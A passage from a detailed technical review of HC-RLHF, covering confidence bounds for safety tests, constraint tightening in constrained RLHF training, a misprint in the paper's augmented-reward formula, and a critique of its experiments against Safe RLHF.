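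With the numbers above, the two terms are 0.19 and 0.07, for a margin of about 0.26. This is much smaller than Hoeffding's 0.68, and both bounds assume independent costs with a known range. The advantage disappears when the sample is small or the costs are very spread out. With 50 prompts, for example, the empirical Bernstein margin is 7.4 and Hoeffding's is 6.1. Zeng and colleagues use a normal approximation in their main method, but list Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds as options for users who want a guarantee that holds for any distribution and sample size.

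Bounds based on betting can be tighter still. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed them for quantities with a known range. For the safety test, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on every test prompt that the candidate's cost will be below τ. Each cost Z multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(τ − Z)

where λ ≥ 0 sets the size of the stake. With τ = 0 and λ = 0.007, a response with a cost of −5 increases the money by 3.5 per cent, and a response with a cost of 10 reduces it by 7 per cent.

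If the candidate is unsafe, its true average cost is above τ, so the bets lose money on average and the gambler's expected total never exceeds £1. The total also can't become negative if the stakes are small enough. Such a total has at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching £10, since otherwise its average would be higher than £1. So for δ = 0.1, the candidate can pass if the gambler's money reaches £10, or £1/δ in general.

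To get an upper confidence bound from this, we play the same game against every possible value of the average, not just τ. The values at which the gambler has made less than £1/δ remain plausible, and U is the highest of them. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) defines betting intervals this way and notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases, each corresponding to a particular way of choosing the stakes. A gambler who chooses better stakes gets a tighter bound.

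Hoeffding's bound has to set its stakes for the largest possible spread, whereas a betting method can adjust its stake λ as the costs come in, as long as it fixes each stake before seeing the next cost. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the benefit with data between 0 and 1 that have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. Their intervals adapt to the small spread and lopsided shape, and outperform those from the other methods in the comparison.

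In the 4,000-prompt example, a constant stake of λ = 0.007 gives a margin of about 0.17, which is close to the best for a constant stake. A method that has to learn a good λ along the way would do slightly worse. This version of the bet needs no lower limit on costs. With such a small stake, only a cost more than about 143 above τ could make the gambler's money negative, so clipping is much less of a problem than for Hoeffding's bound.

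| Bound | Assumption besides independence | Margin with 4,000 prompts | Prompts to certify a slack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | Normally distributed sample average | 0.10 | 4,100 |
| Betting, well-chosen constant stake | Known upper limit on costs | 0.17 | 11,500 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range of costs | 0.26 | 20,200 |
| Hoeffding | Known range of costs | 0.68 | 184,000 |

The Student's t bound has the smallest margin because it assumes the normal approximation holds, but that approximation can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. At this sample size, HC-RLHF could use a betting bound instead, which would increase the margin by about 0.07 in average cost. The guarantee would then no longer depend on normality, the assumption that makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian instead of Seldonian. With a few hundred prompts, the increase would be larger, though still well below the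 increase from using Hoeffding's bound.

Betting also lets the user stop the test early. The limit of δ applies throughout the game, so the user can watch the gambler's money and stop as soon as it reaches £1/δ. A clearly safe candidate may pass after a small fraction of the prompts. With the other three bounds, the user has to fix the number of prompts in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first pass would push the probability of failure above δ.

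### Yes-or-no harm labels

If the user limits the share of harmful responses instead of the average cost, each test response gets a label, harmful or not, from a classifier or a human reviewer. Independent yes-or-no labels leave nothing to approximate, because the number of harmful responses in the sample must follow a binomial distribution. If k of the m responses are harmful, the exact upper confidence bound is the share p at which a sample would contain k or fewer harmful responses with probability exactly δ:

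Σ C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of m. If the true share were higher than this p, the probability of seeing so few harmful responses would be below δ.

When none of the responses are harmful, only the j = 0 term remains. The equation becomes (1 − p)^m = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.058 per cent, or about one harmful response in 1,700. Hoeffding's bound for the same result is 1.7 per cent, roughly 30 times as high. The Student's t bound is 0 because the labels are all the same and so have no spread. A user who trusted it would conclude that the policy never gives a harmful response. The exact formula with δ = 0.05 also gives the earlier 1.5 per cent figure for the insulin experiment.

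A candidate can pass the test even if some of its responses are harmful. If the user wants at most 1 per cent of responses to be harmful and δ = 0.1, a candidate passes with up to 31 harmful responses among 4,000. One per cent of 4,000 is 40, and the difference of nine responses plays the same role as the test margin for average costs.

Small samples can be enough if the candidate is very safe. Certifying the 1 per cent limit takes only 230 prompts when none of the responses are harmful. People could review that many by hand, so the safety test would not need the cost model. But a yes-or-no label gives a mildly rude reply the same weight as working instructions for a weapon. A stricter limit would also need a much larger sample, with 0.01 per cent taking about 23,000 prompts and no harmful responses.

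## Tightening the constraint during training

A candidate that only just meets the cost constraint will usually fail the safety test. HC-RLHF therefore trains the policy against a limit stricter than τ, a technique called constraint tightening. The tightening strongly affects how often the procedure returns a model and how helpful that model is.

### Why training exactly to the limit fails

Ordinary constrained training tends to finish with a candidate whose true average cost is τ. Such a candidate passes the test with probability δ, so with δ = 0.1, nine out of ten fail.

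A policy that appears to be exactly at the limit during training is also likely to be above it on new prompts. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a policy, all with a true average cost of τ, and scores each on its own sample of 1,000 prompts. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, each sample average is typically off by about 0.16, and the lowest of the 100 will be about 0.4 below τ. If the developer picks that version, its expected average on the test prompts is still τ, because its low score came from chance in the sample.

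Training involves many more comparisons than this, though they are less visible. Each update moves the policy towards whatever lowers the cost on the current prompts, and some of what it learns applies only to those prompts. For example, it may learn to refuse a dangerous question as worded in the training set but still answer the same question when it is reworded. Chittepu and colleagues say they enlarge the margin in the training constraint because of this multiple comparisons problem.

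### How much slack a candidate needs

Let d = τ − μ be the candidate's slack, the distance between its true average cost μ and the threshold, and let M be the test margin. The candidate passes if Z̄ + M ≤ τ. Subtracting μ and M from both sides gives

Z̄ − μ ≤ d − M

The left side is the error in the sample average, which is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the costs. The test margin is z times that standard deviation, where z is the Student's t multiplier (1.28 for δ = 0.1 and 4,000 prompts). Dividing both sides by σ/√m therefore gives

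P(pass) ≈ Φ( z · (d/M − 1) )

Here Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. A candidate with no slack passes with probability Φ(−z), which is δ. A candidate one test margin below τ passes half the time, since Φ(0) = 0.5, and one two test margins below τ passes with probability Φ(z), or 1 − δ. To pass 99 per cent of the time, a candidate must be 2.8 test margins below τ, which is a little under 0.3 with the earlier test margin of 0.10.

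*CSPI-MT* (2024) uses the same calculation to choose the cutoff for a threshold policy, which acts whenever some measurement crosses the cutoff. The method estimates each cutoff's benefit and noise from a tuning dataset, then computes the probability that it would pass a safety test of a given size. These estimates come from a small fraction of the data, so the chosen cutoff passes less often when the data are noisy and the benefit is slight. *SNPL* (2025) includes a comparison method that first looks for policies predicted to pass the safety test. If it finds none, it picks the policy whose worst estimated lower bound is highest. It then tests the chosen policy on separate data and reverts to the existing policy if the test fails.

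Both methods choose from a list of policies and can calculate how likely each one is to succeed. Training a language model involves no such list, so HC-RLHF has to create the slack by tightening the constraint.

### HC-RLHF's training limit

In place of "average cost at most τ", HC-RLHF trains against

c̄ + K(δ) · s ≤ τ

where c̄ is the sample mean and s the sample standard deviation of the costs of the policy's training responses. The multiplier K(δ) is

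K(δ) = ρ₁ · t(1 − δ, B − 1) / √B + ρ₂ · t(1 − δ, n_s − 1) / √n_s

B is the batch size, the number of responses used in each training update, and n_s is the number of test prompts. The two t values are Student's t multipliers, as in the safety test, for samples of size B and n_s. The coefficients ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the weight of each term. Chittepu and colleagues chose ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

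The second term, multiplied by the standard deviation, equals ρ₂ test margins, so ρ₂ = 2 provides exactly the slack needed for a pass rate of 1 − δ. The first term is meant to cover errors in the cost estimates made during training.

With δ = 0.1 and n_s = 4,000, the size of K depends on whether B is 32 or 128, and the paper's definition of B fits either number. Each of the four GPUs processed 16 prompts at a time and generated two responses to each, which makes 32 responses per GPU and 128 in total.

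| Value of B | First term | Second term | K | Tightening if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one GPU) | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 128 (four GPUs) | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 (costs kept in memory) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The last row is for comparison. During training, HC-RLHF estimates c̄ and s by pooling the latest 256 costs from each GPU, 1,024 in all, rather than from a single batch. If the first term is meant to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates, B should arguably be 1,024, which would make the tightening much smaller.

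On either of the paper's readings, the limit moves by 2.5 to 4.8 points to allow for a test margin of 0.10. That is about 24 to 48 test margins, although moving it by two would give a 90 per cent chance of passing. These are large differences in harm as the cost model measures it. If two responses to the same prompt differ in cost by 2.5, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that an annotator will pick the higher-cost one as more harmful 92 per cent of the time, rising to 99 per cent for a difference of 4.8.

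The first term contributes over 90 per cent of K, which has some odd consequences. Moving from one GPU to four could halve the tightening, although the hardware has no bearing on how much harm a user should accept. Going from 4,000 to 16,000 test prompts would relax the training limit by only 0.1. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.08 to the test margin but raises the tightening from 2.5–4.8 to 4.5–9.0.

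K also doesn't depend on the number of training prompts. It is the same for both training-set sizes in the experiments, 1,000 and 72,000 prompts, even though a policy should overfit much more to the smaller set.

### A penalty on variable cost

Because K is so large, the training constraint can rank policies differently from the safety test. Suppose policy A has an average cost of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, while policy B has an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. B is less harmful on average, and with τ = 0 both would pass the test easily. With K = 0.97, the left side of the training constraint is about −1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so B violates the constraint. With K = 0.50, both satisfy it, but A still has the wider margin.

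So the constraint acts largely as a penalty on variation in cost. This may be desirable, because a policy with a few extremely harmful responses has a higher standard deviation than one with the same average cost and no extremes. But standard deviation counts variation in both directions, so making some harmless responses even milder can also increase the standard deviation and therefore the left side of the constraint.

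### The gradient and the augmented reward

As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier λ turns the constrained problem into one that gradients can handle:

L = E[r̃(x, y)] − λ · (c̄ + K · s − τ)

Here r̃ is the reward after subtracting the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, r − β · log(π / π_ref). Training needs the gradient of L, the direction in which to change the network's weights so that L rises fastest. For any score f(x, y), a standard identity gives

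∇E[f(x, y)] = E[ f(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

To raise the average of f, training should therefore raise the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its f. This handles the reward and the average cost. The standard deviation takes another step because it isn't an average. It is S = √(E[c²] − E[c]²), and the chain rule gives

∇S = (∇E[c²] − 2E[c] · ∇E[c]) / (2S)

Applying the identity to both gradients on the right and collecting the terms shows that training can treat the whole problem as ordinary reinforcement learning with an augmented reward:

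R(x, y) = r̃ − λ · c − λ · K · (c² − 2E[c] · c) / (2S)

Up to a constant that is the same for every response, this is equal to

R(x, y) = r̃ − λ · [ c + K · (c − E[c])² / (2S) ]

In this form, the objective penalizes the policy for a response's cost, as in Safe RLHF, and also for the squared distance between that cost and the average.

Chittepu and colleagues divide by 2S throughout their derivation, but their final formula for the augmented reward divides by 2E[c]. This looks like a misprint, but it would cause serious errors in code that used the formula. A policy that meets a limit of 0 has a negative average cost, so dividing by E[c] reverses the sign of the last term and rewards variability. The term also grows without bound as the average cost approaches 0.

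The table below gives the penalty for several responses relative to a response of average cost, when λ = 1, K = 0.97, the average cost is −5 and the standard deviation is 5. A negative number means that training favours the response over one of average cost, before counting its reward.

| Cost of the response | Plain constraint | Tightened constraint | Closing formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
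| −15 | −10 | −0.3 | −19.7 |
| −10 | −5 | −2.6 | −7.4 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 15 | 36.8 | −6.8 |

The correct formula penalises the most harmful response more than twice as much as the plain constraint would. Training with the misprinted formula would favour that response over an average one.

The first two rows show a side effect of the correct formula. A response with a cost of −15 is much milder than one with a cost of −10, but it gets less credit. Each extra point of cost changes the penalty by λ · (1 + K · (c − E[c]) / S). This change is negative once c is more than S/K below the average, so beyond that point a milder response earns a lower augmented reward. The threshold is about one standard deviation below the average with K = 0.97 and about two with K = 0.50. Little is lost if these very mild responses are mostly blanket refusals,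 but the user didn't ask for this effect when setting τ.

HC-RLHF trains the policy on the augmented reward using REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The policy generates two responses to each prompt. The update then raises the log-probability of the response with the higher augmented reward and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the difference between the two rewards. Any constant added to the reward cancels out, and unlike PPO, the method needs no additional network to predict rewards.

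The true E[c] and S are unknown, so the 1,024 stored costs provide running estimates of them. Each GPU generates 32 responses per batch and keeps the costs of its latest 256, so the oldest costs come from the policy about eight batches earlier. The estimates therefore lag slightly behind the policy, which matters most when the policy is changing fast.

The multiplier responds to the same running estimates. Chittepu and colleagues use the same kind of alternating updates as Safe RLHF, a scheme known as dual ascent, and otherwise follow its settings. Putting the tightened constraint into Safe RLHF's update rule gives

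ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (c̄ + K · s − τ)

Suppose the threshold is 0, the average cost is −2 and the standard deviation is 5. Safe RLHF would lower λ because the average cost is 2 below the threshold. In HC-RLHF with K = 0.97, the tightened constraint is violated by about 2.9, so λ goes up and training continues to push the cost down.

### Tightening does not guarantee anything

Only the safety test provides a guarantee, because a policy that meets the tightened constraint may still have a true average cost above τ. In an extreme case, a policy could memorise the training prompts, refuse all of them and answer every other dangerous question in full. It would satisfy the training constraint by a wide margin, whatever the value of K. Dual ascent also reaches the limit only approximately, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are tuned and don't correspond to any probability of failure.

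Training data alone could in principle provide a guarantee, but the margin would have to cover every policy that training might have produced. The simplest way to do this is to divide δ equally among them. A model with 3 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 48 billion possible settings. With 72,000 training prompts and costs spanning 40 points, Hoeffding's bound would then require a margin of about 19,000 points. Learning theory has much tighter arguments, but testing one frozen candidate on fresh prompts removes the need to cover the other policies, and the margin is only 0.10 under the normal approximation.

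### Lost helpfulness and failed tests

Too little slack wastes training runs, because the candidate fails and the user gets No Solution Found, while too much makes the policy more cautious than the user asked for. To compare these losses, suppose a policy trained exactly to τ would be worth 10 points of reward more than the user's fallback, and each point of slack reduces reward by one point. This amounts to assuming that the multiplier λ, which measures that rate, is 1. The test is the same as before, with a margin of 0.10.

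| Slack below τ | Chance of passing | Gain if the candidate passes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| 2.5 | almost 100% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4.8 | almost 100% | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The best slack here is about 0.32. It hardly depends on how good the new policy is, and would still be 0.27 if the policy were worth only 2 points more than the fallback. This is because the chance of passing climbs from 10 to 99 per cent over a very narrow range of slack, and more slack beyond that brings almost no benefit. The loss from heavy tightening is probably larger than the model predicts, because each further point of tightening tends to sacrifice more as the limit gets stricter.

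By this estimate, HC-RLHF tightens the constraint far more than necessary, unless the policy's cost is much higher on new prompts than on training prompts. That gap would have to be about 2.2 to 4.5 points to justify a tightening of 2.5 to 4.8. A user could measure the gap by holding out a few thousand training prompts, doing a trial run on the rest, and comparing the average cost on the two sets. Instead of using ρ₁, the user could then set the tightening to the gap, which they can check, plus two or three test margins.

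Requiring a safety guarantee can also delay improvements in an algorithm that keeps learning from new data. In the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues found that the standard algorithm began to behave safely somewhat before the quasi-Seldonian one began to return new dosing policies frequently, at roughly 100 to 150 days of data. During that time, a safe improvement may exist that the algorithm cannot yet show to be safe. They attribute this lag to requiring a guarantee and note that it would be much longer with a less data-efficient algorithm.

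### Margins in reinforcement learning theory

Researchers in reinforcement learning theory also tighten constraints, usually to meet a stricter goal they call zero constraint violation. This means that every policy that runs during learning stays within the limit. There is no separate test, so the guarantee has to come from the margin alone.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) achieves this for environments with a finite number of states and actions. Its algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, which encourages it to explore, and costs pessimistically, which keeps it within the limit. With high probability, none of the policies it runs over T episodes violates a constraint, and the gap between the final policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The safety margin in its cost estimates narrows as it collects data, whereas K(δ) doesn't narrow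 during training because the batch size is fixed.

This guarantee needs a strictly feasible policy, one whose cost is below the limit. Suppose the safest available policy is 1 point below the limit. If the margin is 2 points at the start, when the algorithm has little data about the environment, no policy satisfies the tightened constraint, so the algorithm has none it can safely run. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the learner starts with a strictly feasible policy and its costs. If it starts with only the policy, it can estimate the costs conservatively and still avoid all violations. If it starts with neither, it cannot avoid some early violations, but their total stays below a constant however long learning continues.

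Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly assume, for robots and other systems with continuous movements, that at least one policy is some fixed distance Δ below the limit under every version of the environment that the learner initially considers possible. They argue that no policy can be certified as safe without such prior knowledge. They also criticize existing methods for tightening the constraint too much. Their own method draws a finite number of plausible models of the environment and requires the policy to meet a tightened constraint in all of them. As data accumulate, the models become more similar and the method becomes less conservative. The formal guarantee can require a very large number of models, but far fewer were enough in practice.

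HC-RLHF needs a strictly feasible policy too, since some policy has to satisfy c̄ + K · s ≤ τ. This requirement is usually easy to meet for a language model, because a policy that refuses everything should have a low average cost and little variation. That policy is useless, though, and may be far from the reference model. If no policy could meet the tightened constraint, λ would keep rising until helpfulness no longer affected training. The user would find out only after training, from a very unhelpful candidate or a failed test.

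All of these margins concern average cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead limit the actual cost of each action, as when a doctor choosing a dose wants this patient's side effects to stay below a threshold. Their constraint adds κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) to the expected cost and scales the sum by the strength of the dose, where κ measures the size of the random variation and δ is the accepted chance that a single outcome exceeds the threshold. Their algorithm doesn't need to be given a safe action, because a dose of zero has no cost.

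This margin has no √m in the denominator because more data improve the estimate of the expected cost but don't reduce the variation between patients. With κ = 5 and δ = 0.1, the margin for a full dose is 10.7, about a hundred times the test margin of 0.10 for an average.

HC-RLHF tightens the limit by 2.5 to 4.8, which lies between the two and is large enough to affect single responses as well as the average. If costs were normally distributed, a policy exactly at the tightened limit would exceed τ on about 17 per cent of responses with K = 0.97, or 31 per cent with K = 0.50, compared with half for a policy whose average cost was exactly τ.

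## What the experiments showed

Chittepu and colleagues compared the helpfulness and harmlessness of models trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. In separate experiments, they checked whether HC-RLHF returned unsafe models at a rate above δ.

### Models, data and the comparison method

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with 1.5 to about 3 billion weights. They first used supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, an open set of instructions with example responses. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. They left out the extra loss terms that Dai and colleagues had used for the cost model, so no safe or unsafe labels determine what a cost of 0 means.

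The experiments used δ = 0.1, with 4,000 prompts set aside for the safety test. All figures here are from the June 2025 preprint, which predates the paper's publication in RLJ.

HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF used the same reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues call the training constraint the key difference between the two methods, but the optimisers probably differed too. They trained HC-RLHF with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, whereas the public Safe RLHF code, which they otherwise followed, uses PPO. They don't mention changing Safe RLHF's optimiser for the comparison. Any gap between the two methods could therefore come partly from the optimiser.

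### No failures in 30 trials

The failure-rate experiment used the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0. In each of 30 trials, the researchers drew 1,000 training samples at random from a larger set, allowing repeats (bootstrap resampling), and measured the resulting model's average cost on a large held-out dataset. No trial returned a model over the limit, and every candidate passed the safety test.

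The true failure rate could still be above 0, even though none of the 30 trials failed. The exact binomial formula gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 9.5 per cent, barely under the promised 10 per cent. If the true rate were 9.5 per cent, 30 trials would still produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time. With 28 trials and no failures, the bound would have been above 10 per cent, and a single failure in 30 would have raised it to 14.9 per cent.

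The result is consistent with the guarantee, but it gives no evidence that the safety test can catch an unsafe model. All 30 candidates passed and none was over the limit, so there was no unsafe candidate for the test to reject. HC-RLHF would have produced the same result with a faulty test that passed everything, or with no test at all. The trials instead measured how often the training produces a safe candidate. Under these conditions, we can be 95 per cent confident that it does so at least 90.5 per cent of the time.

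This outcome was likely because HC-RLHF tightens the limit by roughly 24 to 48 test margins, and a candidate needs fewer than three to pass almost every time. The finished models may have been even further below the limit. In the main comparison, 98 to 99 per cent of Qwen2-1.5B's responses had a cost below 0. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, their average would be at least two standard deviations, or about 100 test margins, below the limit. The models in the failure-rate trials had less training data and may have differed, but they would have had to differ greatly to come near the limit.

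Chittepu and colleagues also don't say whether each trial used a new set of 4,000 test prompts. The guarantee accounts for the chance that the test prompts drawn are unusually mild. If all 30 trials shared one set, the experiments included only one such draw.

### Stricter thresholds

A second experiment made the limit harder to meet. The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B and 72,000 training samples to test five thresholds, with one trial for each. They then checked on held-out data whether the average cost was at or below the threshold.

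| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The researchers don't explicitly say whether they retrained Safe RLHF for each threshold. They describe the experiment as testing whether each method outputs a safe model at different values of τ, which suggests that they did. But a single Safe RLHF model with an average cost of −8 would produce the same row. If they used a single model, HC-RLHF would have had a target of −12 to train towards and Safe RLHF would not, so the last two columns would not be a fair comparison.

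If they did retrain it, two failures in five are unsurprising, because a method that trains right up to the limit should end slightly above it about half the time. The table also doesn't show how large the violations were. An average of −8.9 against a limit of −9 would be a trivial failure, while an average of −7 would suggest that the training had not worked.

Five trials per method are too few to distinguish the methods statistically. If both methods were equally likely to fail, and two of the ten trials failed, there would be a 22 per cent chance that both were Safe RLHF trials. Chittepu and colleagues say that a single trial is not enough to judge Safe RLHF's failure rate at a given threshold. Their argument is that Safe RLHF offers no guarantee, which is true regardless of the results in the table.

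HC-RLHF's row still shows that training with the method can push a 3-billion-weight model's average cost down to −12 on new prompts. With a standard deviation of 5, the tightened limit would have been somewhere between −14.5 and −16.8. But the researchers don't report the reward at any of these thresholds, and a model that refused nearly everything could also have been safe in all five columns. A user choosing between τ = −4 and τ = −12 would need to know how much less helpful the stricter limit makes the model.

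### Scores from the reward and cost models

The main comparison first scored responses with the reward and cost models used in training, where a cost above 0 marks a response as harmful. For all three base models, HC-RLHF produced fewer responses with a cost above 0 than Safe RLHF did, and between 97 and 99 per cent of its responses were below 0. That share was almost the same whether HC-RLHF's response had a higher or a lower reward than Safe RLHF's, so HC-RLHF did not get higher rewards by giving more harmful answers.

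When both methods gave a safe response, HC-RLHF's response had the higher reward 70.2 per cent of the time for Llama and 92.2 per cent for Qwen2.5.

HC-RLHF surprisingly scored higher on reward than Safe RLHF despite its stricter cost limit. Every policy that meets the tightened constraint also meets the plain one, so the best policy under the plain constraint must do at least as well on the training objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. There are two likely explanations. Safe RLHF's training may have stopped short of the best policy available to it, perhaps because it used a different optimiser, or HC-RLHF may have gained reward by drifting further from the reference model. Either way, the stricter limit doesn't explain the gain, and Safe RLHF might match it with the same optimiser.

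These scores are also biased, because each policy was trained to do well on the same networks used to score it. An outside judge is a useful check on this bias.

### Scores from an outside judge

The judge was another language model. The main text calls it GPT-4, but the appendix specifies gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The researchers randomly swapped the order of the two responses because such judges can favour whichever comes first.

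The researchers used 100 unseen test prompts for separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For an overall judgement, they used a public list of prompts from the Safe RLHF project, covering eight categories such as crime, privacy and insults. They told the judge to put harmlessness first. The published percentages for this list correspond to 83 prompts.

The last column below is calculated from the published percentages, excluding ties. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each method were equally likely to win.

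| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% | 10% |

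HC-RLHF is ahead in every row, but only the two helpfulness results are firm. For Llama, its lead on harmlessness is 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17. Across both models, HC-RLHF has 95 harmlessness wins to 62 losses. If the two sets of judgements were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. So HC-RLHF is probably somewhat less harmful by the judge's ratings, though the difference could be small. For Llama, it matches or beats Safe RLHF in all eight categories, but with about ten prompts per category, this adds little evidence.

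The judge's verdicts also suggest that the reward model's scores overstate the improvement in Qwen2.5. By those scores, HC-RLHF won 92 per cent of the safe pairs for Qwen2.5 and 70 per cent for Llama. In the comparisons the judge decided, it won 66 and 65 per cent. The prompts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it is hard to explain a gap of 22 points on one measure and 1 point on the other by the prompts alone.

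Both methods improved greatly on the fine-tuned models they started from. For Llama, HC-RLHF won 85 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons with the starting model and lost 7 per cent, while Safe RLHF won 77 per cent and lost 6 per cent. For Qwen2.5, HC-RLHF won 81 per cent and Safe RLHF won 61 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from what both methods share, which is training with separate reward and cost models.

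These calculations account only for chance variation in which prompts the judge saw. The researchers compared one trained model from each method, and a second training run with a different random seed could give a different result. In their later paper on RAD, Chittepu and colleagues do report spreads for their win rates, such as 68.1 per cent, plus or minus 2.6, for Safe RLHF against its starting model.

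### Missing comparisons

Chittepu and colleagues always used tightened training and the safety test together, so the results don't show what each one contributes. Two further combinations would separate them:

- Tightened training without a test. On the evidence of the 30 trials, this would have done just as well as the full method at τ = 0.
- Safe RLHF followed by the safety test. This would show how many candidates fail in practice without tightening.

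A third useful comparison would be to train Safe RLHF to a limit 0.3 below τ, which should be enough slack, and then test it. If its candidates passed reliably and were more helpful than HC-RLHF's, the complicated constraint that includes the standard deviation would be unnecessary.

No experiment included a candidate known to be close to the threshold, and none reported a result of "No Solution Found". The experiments therefore did not measure how often the procedure rejects safe models, or how many test prompts it needs before it starts returning them. The failure-rate experiment also used only one amount of training data, whereas Thomas and colleagues varied the amount in 2019.

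The base models were also small. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model's size, because the safety test uses only the costs of its responses. But size might change how tightening affects helpfulness, and how much a policy's cost differs between training prompts and new ones. A larger model can memorise more of its training data but may also generalise better from it, so results at 3 billion weights are a poor guide to models hundreds of times that size.

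The most serious omission is human judgement of safety. The HC-RLHF results rely entirely on a cost model and a language-model judge, whereas Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label their models' responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a human comparison of methods including Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. A sample of that size would reduce the margin of error on HC-RLHF's harmlessness lead from about 17 points to about 5, but it still couldn't settle small differences. For example, that paper's method won 51.9 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons against SACPO, a stronger competitor than Safe RLHF, and that result is within sampling error of an even split.

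### How to measure the failure rate

The safety test can be checked thoroughly without training new models. One finished policy generates a response to each of 50,000 prompts, and the cost model scores them all. These 50,000 costs are treated as the whole population, so their average is the true average by definition. Setting τ just below that average makes the policy unsafe by a tiny amount. The test is then run repeatedly, each time on 4,000 costs drawn at random with replacement.

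If the normal approximation holds, the policy should pass in about 10 per cent of the draws. With 10,000 draws, which a computer can run quickly, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so a pass rate of 12 per cent would clearly show that the Student's t bound is too lenient for these costs. The same costs would also show how well the other upper confidence bounds work, and varying τ would give the rate at which safe candidates fail.

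Checking the whole procedure requires repeated training, with fresh training and test prompts each time. The trials should include many unsafe candidates. One way to do this is to train a few pilot models and set the test's threshold at their median average cost, without changing the training. About half of the later candidates will then exceed the threshold. If the test passes at most one in ten of those, the failure rate will be 5 per cent or less.

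Thirty trials would be too few to show that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, they would produce no failures only 21 per cent of the time, and a single failure would leave the upper bound above 10 per cent. About 180 trials would give an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is below 10 per cent, with up to 11 failures allowed. A test that passed everything would produce about 90 failures in 180 trials, so a faulty test would be noticed, whereas it could have gone unnoticed in the original experiment.

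This requires 180 training runs, six times as many as Chittepu and colleagues carried out, but each run uses a small model and 1,000 training samples. The researchers could also find out what happens without the test by counting how many of the same 180 candidates were unsafe. Another 180 runs without tightening would complete the comparison.

All of these experiments measure failure by the cost model's own scores. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) set a stricter standard for a related method, POSTPI, which learns from a dataset of preferences. POSTPI guarantees that the chance of returning a policy with a lower true reward than the user's initial policy is at most δ, even though the algorithm never observes the true reward. They tested it in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks where researchers can look up the true reward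 and count the failures directly. Language models have no such record of true harm. The nearest substitute would be to have people label a sample of responses from each returned model. At 100 responses per model, 180 trials would take up to 18,000 labels.

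## The assumptions about the data

The safety test limits the probability of failure to δ only if the test prompts had no influence on the policy or the cost model, are independent of one another, and come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. HC-RLHF's version also requires the average cost of a sample to be normally distributed.

### Independence from training

HC-RLHF keeps its test prompts out of the policy's training. The cost model's training should exclude them too, because that model scores the test. Chittepu and colleagues draw all their prompts from the distribution they used for reward modelling, but they don't say whether they excluded the 4,000 test prompts from the BeaverTails comparisons they used to train the cost model.

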